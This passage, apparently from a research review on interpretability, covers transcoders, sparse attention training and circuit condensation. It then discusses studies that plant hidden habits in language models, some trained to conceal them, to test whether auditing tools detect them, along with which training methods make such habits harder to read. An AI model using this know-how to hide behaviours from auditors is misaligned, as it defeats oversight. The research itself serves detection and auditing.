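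The sparsity penalty encourages this. In a common version, letting an active feature write to more layers adds much less to the penalty than activating more features. The penalty for one feature that writes to four layers with equal strength is only twice the penalty for writing to one layer, whereas the penalty for four separate features would be four times as large.

The same thing may happen in real models. When the language model Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence, it predicts "sell" after a list of other verbs. When analysed with a separate transcoder for each layer, the model appears to combine memory of the licence with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. With a cross-layer transcoder, it appears to rely almost entirely on memorization. Changing the general verb features made the model predict "selling" instead. In an invented licence, the same change pushed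 its predictions towards other "-ing" forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". Both results are evidence that the model uses these features. But nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so this comparison is less conclusive than the one with hand-set weights.

Checking an imitation's intermediate results is a natural but imperfect safeguard. Two sorting programs whose memory must match after every step are probably the same program, but work in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows that transcoders can work differently from the model even when researchers train them to match it layer by layer. Barez and colleagues point out that the original model may therefore have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the imitation.

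### Making attention sparse after training

Another approach is to change the model itself until its circuits are small. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention in existing language models. The method adds a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the query and key, and a closed gate passes nothing.

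Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the language-modelling loss at or below a target. It automatically puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the target and less when the loss is above it.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

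Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. For GPT-2, which the team trained on 64-token passages, this leaves only a few open connections per head in each passage. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to about 100 times fewer edges. When GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, the few heads that remained showed the regular pattern of induction heads.

This reduces capability far less than training with sparse weights from the start does. But the MLP layers stay dense, and the original model may have spread the same information over many more connections. The training also rewards matching the original's predictions, which does not ensure that the two models compute them in the same way.

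### Circuit Condensation

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour at a time. The method treats each attention head and MLP layer as a component, so the number of connections ranges from 2,041 in GPT-2 Small to 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, the largest model.

Every prompt comes with an altered version that has a different answer. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and the altered prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name. Closing a connection means sending the activation from the altered prompt through it. The method then repeats four steps:

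1. **Rank.** Estimate how much each open connection matters, using a version of the integrated gradients that Hilton and colleagues applied to the CoinRun agent.
2. **Prune.** Close the lowest-ranked 30% of the open connections.
3. **Heal.** Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the pruned model's predictions match the original's. The original weights stay fixed.
4. **Accept or restore.** Keep the cut only if task accuracy stays within 5 percentage points and perplexity on separate text rises by no more than 5%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. If a cut fails, go back to the last accepted state and try one half as large.

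The healing step trains the adapter on the original model's predictions, because training on the right answers could teach the adapter a new way to do the task.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models, which makes 32 settings. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the strongest method for unmodified models in 30 of them, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The reduction was about 18-fold for the name task and for repeating patterns, 5.1-fold for verb agreement, and 2.7-fold for completing Python documentation. Running the same loop without the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from a better search.

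Small circuits allow tests that are impossible on large ones, such as trying every subset of the connections. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 has 2⁴⁰⁰. Senthil Kumar tried every subset for the 19 circuits that were small enough. Eleven of them contained no smaller circuit that still worked. In the worst case, the loop had kept 12 connections when 3 were enough. Removing connections in pairs also showed that every circuit has some connections that depend on each other, which tests of one connection at a time would miss.

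The perplexity limit gave less protection than it seems to, because it used a mixture of text that included prompts resembling the tasks. On ordinary Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by a median of 9%, and by more than 5% in more than half of the settings. The circuits also depend on how connections are removed. When Senthil Kumar used average activations instead of those from altered prompts, accuracy on some Python circuits fell to zero. Drori raises a similar worry, that a circuit may work only under the kind of removal used to find it.

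### Does the altered model explain the original?

Across all runs, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of new test prompts. The median divergence between their predictions was 0.215. At that divergence, if the original were certain of the next token, the circuit would give it a probability of about 81%. The agreement is fairly close, but the healing step trains the circuit to match the original's predictions.

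Predicting the original model's mistakes is a harder test. Senthil Kumar ranked prompts by the circuit's confidence and measured how often a prompt the original model got wrong ranked below one it got right. Guessing would score 0.5. Condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the original model, and did better in 10 of 11 settings. However, the original model's circuits scored 0.981 at their full size, so the larger circuit is usually better for someone who only wants to predict mistakes.

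The name task lets us check the mechanism, because Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already assigned roles to 26 of GPT-2's attention heads.

| Name task in GPT-2 | Condensed circuit | Circuit from unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 58 | 256 |
| Attention heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads with a known role | 17 | 25 |
| Divergence from the original's predictions | 0.056 | 0.50 |
| Interventions with the predicted effect | 93.0% | 73.5% |

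The condensed circuit contains fewer unexplained heads but leaves out nine of the known ones. Three of those nine are backup heads, which mainly take over when other heads fail. Senthil Kumar therefore describes the circuit as sufficient for the task but not a reconstruction of the whole mechanism.

The interventions in the last row changed the information that certain heads pass on about which name to avoid repeating. The answer then changed as the published algorithm predicts 93% of the time in the condensed circuit, but only 64.5% in the full, unmodified GPT-2. Circuit size may affect this comparison, as Senthil Kumar notes. But the comparison suggests that condensation made the network follow the published algorithm more closely than GPT-2 does, perhaps by removing other ways of reaching the answer.

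The retained connections were already important before condensation. The usual method for unmodified models also selected nearly all of them, with a median overlap of 100%, compared with 8% expected by chance. But the same connections can carry different information after the adapter changes the model.

The test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts, so these comparisons don't rule out the kind of failure that Drori found with same-gender names. Performance on harder versions of the name task got worse in three of the four model families, which is some evidence of a problem.

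## One habit, many training methods: language models with planted behaviours

Interpretability tools are hard to test on ordinary language models because nobody knows what the tools should find. Researchers therefore train a known habit into a model and check whether a tool can detect it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it.

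Researchers can also plant habits in models to test whether training data affect readability. If two training methods produce equally strong habits but a tool finds only one of them, the choice of method is probably the reason.

### A trace on unrelated text

The usual way to plant a habit is narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples about a single subject. Cloud and Slocum (2025) warned in *Narrow finetuning is different* that this can make the subject unnaturally prominent in the model. Slocum had trained false facts into models to use as test cases, and colleagues found signs of those facts in the activations before anyone asked a relevant question.

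Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such signs in 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions, they then calculated

trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

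in the middle layer. When they converted the traces into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model. One model had learned to prefer cats from training on nothing but lists of numbers. Its trace gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

A language model acting as an investigator identified the broad subject for 91% of the models when it had these results and could send each model five prompts. An investigator with 50 prompts but no access to the traces identified it for 39%.

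Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along the trace v with the original model's value:

new activation = h + ((h₀ − h)·v / |v|²) v

where h is the activation after fine-tuning and h₀ the one before. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models they tested. On unrelated text it improved predictions in two of them, as the explanation implies. The third had changed so much that replacing other directions also did some harm.

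If the trace comes from a shared subject, varying the subjects should weaken it. When Minder and colleagues added unrelated text to 40,000 documents about false facts, 4,000 passages were enough to weaken the trace substantially. But the models also became less likely to treat the false facts as true, especially one Llama model, so the trace may have weakened partly because the habit did. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

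### Seven ways to plant the same habit

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared training methods while keeping the strength of the habit about the same. They trained 61 models, each with about one billion parameters and one of three harmless habits. Some models give false baking advice, such as using butter straight from the freezer. Some favour Italian dishes when discussing food, and others mention submarines when discussing military matters.

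In the most realistic of their seven methods, they planted the habit during the model's normal preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. This required a model with public training data, so they used OLMo 2. The pairs they altered or added made up less than 2.5% of the data for this stage.

The other six methods add the habit after normal training has ended. Three of them use preference pairs, demonstrations of the habit, or synthetic documents that express it indirectly, and the other three mix each of these with an equal amount of unrelated text. The team also applied all seven methods to a second base model, Gemma 3, giving 42 combinations of habit, method and base model. They used the remaining 19 models to test the effects of the source and order of the data.

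For each habit, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models trained with each method showed it about equally often. On relevant questions, the habit appeared in roughly 30% of answers for baking, 12% for Italian food and 75% to 80% for submarines. On unrelated questions, it appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The submarine models trained on documents were too easy to identify from their ordinary answers, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

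In a shorter summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the team suspects that the training methods still produce differences in behaviour even when the models show the habit equally often.

They used four tools to look for the habits:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Steering adds the average activation difference to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning.
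- The logit lens applies the model's output weights to activations from inside the model, to show which tokens they favour.
- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for differences in how layers represent information.

In the main tests, all four tools worked on the difference between the model with the planted habit and an earlier version without it. For the oracles and steering, a language model that had not been told the habit had to guess it from the results. For the two lenses, a judge that had been told the habit picked out the related tokens, and the score was their total probability.

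### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

The logit-lens scores for the OLMo submarine models show how large the differences can be.

| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Probability on related tokens, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Woven into normal preference training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs afterwards, mixed with other text | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
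| Demonstrations afterwards, mixed with other text | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations afterwards, alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The score varies 20-fold across the five models, although the habit is about equally common in all of them. The model with the strongest habit has the lowest score.

For the Italian-food habit, the woven-in model instead had the highest logit-lens score, but that score was only 2.4%, from a layer where scores were generally no higher than the noise level. The results were more consistent for oracles and steering, where the woven-in model was nearly always the hardest or second hardest to read, for every habit and both base models. With oracles, the investigator's guesses were right 10.8% of the time for woven-in models, compared with 41.1% for all trained models combined. Habits were also hard to find in distilled models, which learn from another trained model's answers,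 and the guesses for these were right 16.3% of the time on average.

The ranking of the other methods changed with the habit, the tool and sometimes the base model. Testing a tool on models trained with only one method is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in general.

The tools also depended heavily on having an earlier version of the model for comparison. For the last model in the table, the logit lens put 68.7% of the probability on related tokens when applied to the difference between the two versions, but only 0.0012% when applied to the planted model alone at the same layer. Someone examining a real model for an unknown habit may not have a version from before the habit was learned.

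### Mixing, data source and order

Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably hide the habits. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and changed little in four. Logit-lens scores tended to fall, as they did for the submarine models in the table, but many of the other scores were too low to compare.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which much less unrelated text had a clear effect. The results may differ partly because Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about the false facts fixed, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the habit fixed. An OLMo model trained on preference pairs needed 2,688 examples without mixing and 13,504 with it to give false baking advice at about the same rate. Half of the larger set was unrelated, so the mixed model saw about 2.5 times as many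 examples of the habit. This extra training could restore some of the trace.

However, a weaker habit cannot explain the whole earlier effect, because in two of the three models the trace faded with much less loss of the false facts. The two studies also used different models and tests. About 36% of the dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for most of their mixing was duplicates, so it was less varied than they had intended.

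The source of the examples also affected how readable the models were. For the main submarine models, the team took existing conversations and had a language model rewrite the answers to mention submarines. For five more OLMo models, a language model wrote both the questions and the answers. These fully synthetic examples generally produced less readable models than the rewritten conversations did at a similar habit strength, but the size of the difference varied by method. The team did not identify which property of the data caused the difference, and they tested this on only one habit.

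Shuffling the examples into two other random orders changed little. This test covered only the baking habit, which was already hard to read, so scores had little room to fall. It also provides little evidence about planned orders, such as the one that determined the main frequency in LeDoux's modular-addition networks.

### A trace or a clearer algorithm?

Training data can therefore change how easily a tool finds a habit, even when the habit is equally strong. But the habit may be easier to find because unnaturally concentrated data left a trace in the model, and such a trace doesn't necessarily make the model's algorithm clearer. For example, we can tell what the training was about from the word "submarine" in an activation difference, but not how the model recognises a military question or works a submarine into its answer.

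A model could have a simple circuit for the habit and still score badly, because the oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the habit and would miss a circuit that is active only on military questions. A test with sparse autoencoders gives some support for this. On unrelated prompts, the share of features related to the habit rose above the noise level in only one of 12 Gemma models. On military prompts, the share of features related to submarines rose above it in all five submarine models. The corresponding test for Italian food found almost nothing, and Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because the tool was so noisy.

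The diversity hypothesis links readable features to varied data, but it covers only features that a task requires, such as the buzzsaw detector in CoinRun. The readable traces here came from narrow data and are not features of that kind, so they don't contradict the hypothesis.

A planted habit is a narrow addition to a model that already has features for subjects such as food and submarines. If all the new examples share a subject, the model can lower its loss by signalling that subject on all text. More varied examples remove this incentive, which makes the habit harder to detect on unrelated text. The underlying features need not become less readable, so variety could still make a task's features clearer.

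These studies of planted habits don't test whether variety also makes the habit's circuit clearer. One could test this by finding the circuit behind the habit in each of two models with equally strong habits, then checking both circuits with ablations.

### Larger models and a reply

Results from one-billion-parameter models with harmless habits may not carry over to larger models or more serious behaviour. *AuditBench* partly tests this, since its main models have 70 billion parameters and habits such as opposing AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to investigate than models trained on demonstrations. In models given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that use activations raised an investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models, while success stayed at about 34% for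 demonstration-trained models. The training method therefore seems to matter in large models too, but the researchers did not match the strength of the habits, which could explain some of the difference.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original in other respects. Its score correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and with the quality of ordinary conversation (0.61). One would not expect this from the idea of unnatural traces. One possible reason is that fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that make a habit harder to read, while also leaving a trace that makes the habit easier to read.

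The same researchers then trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to have biases in answering medical questions, and examined the 163 models that had clearly learned them. One bias was choosing weaker medication for Asian patients, and the Jacobian lens revealed more about it in models with higher medical accuracy. Another was diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis regardless of the evidence, and the lens revealed less about it in models that were better at conversation. As Wang, Bau and Wallace point out, these are correlations. They don't show that preserving a model's abilities changes its readability.

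Fine-tuning on the medical questions left almost no trace on unrelated text, even without chat data mixed in, so narrow training does not always leave a trace. Mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning less like the original's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning texts contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the habit.
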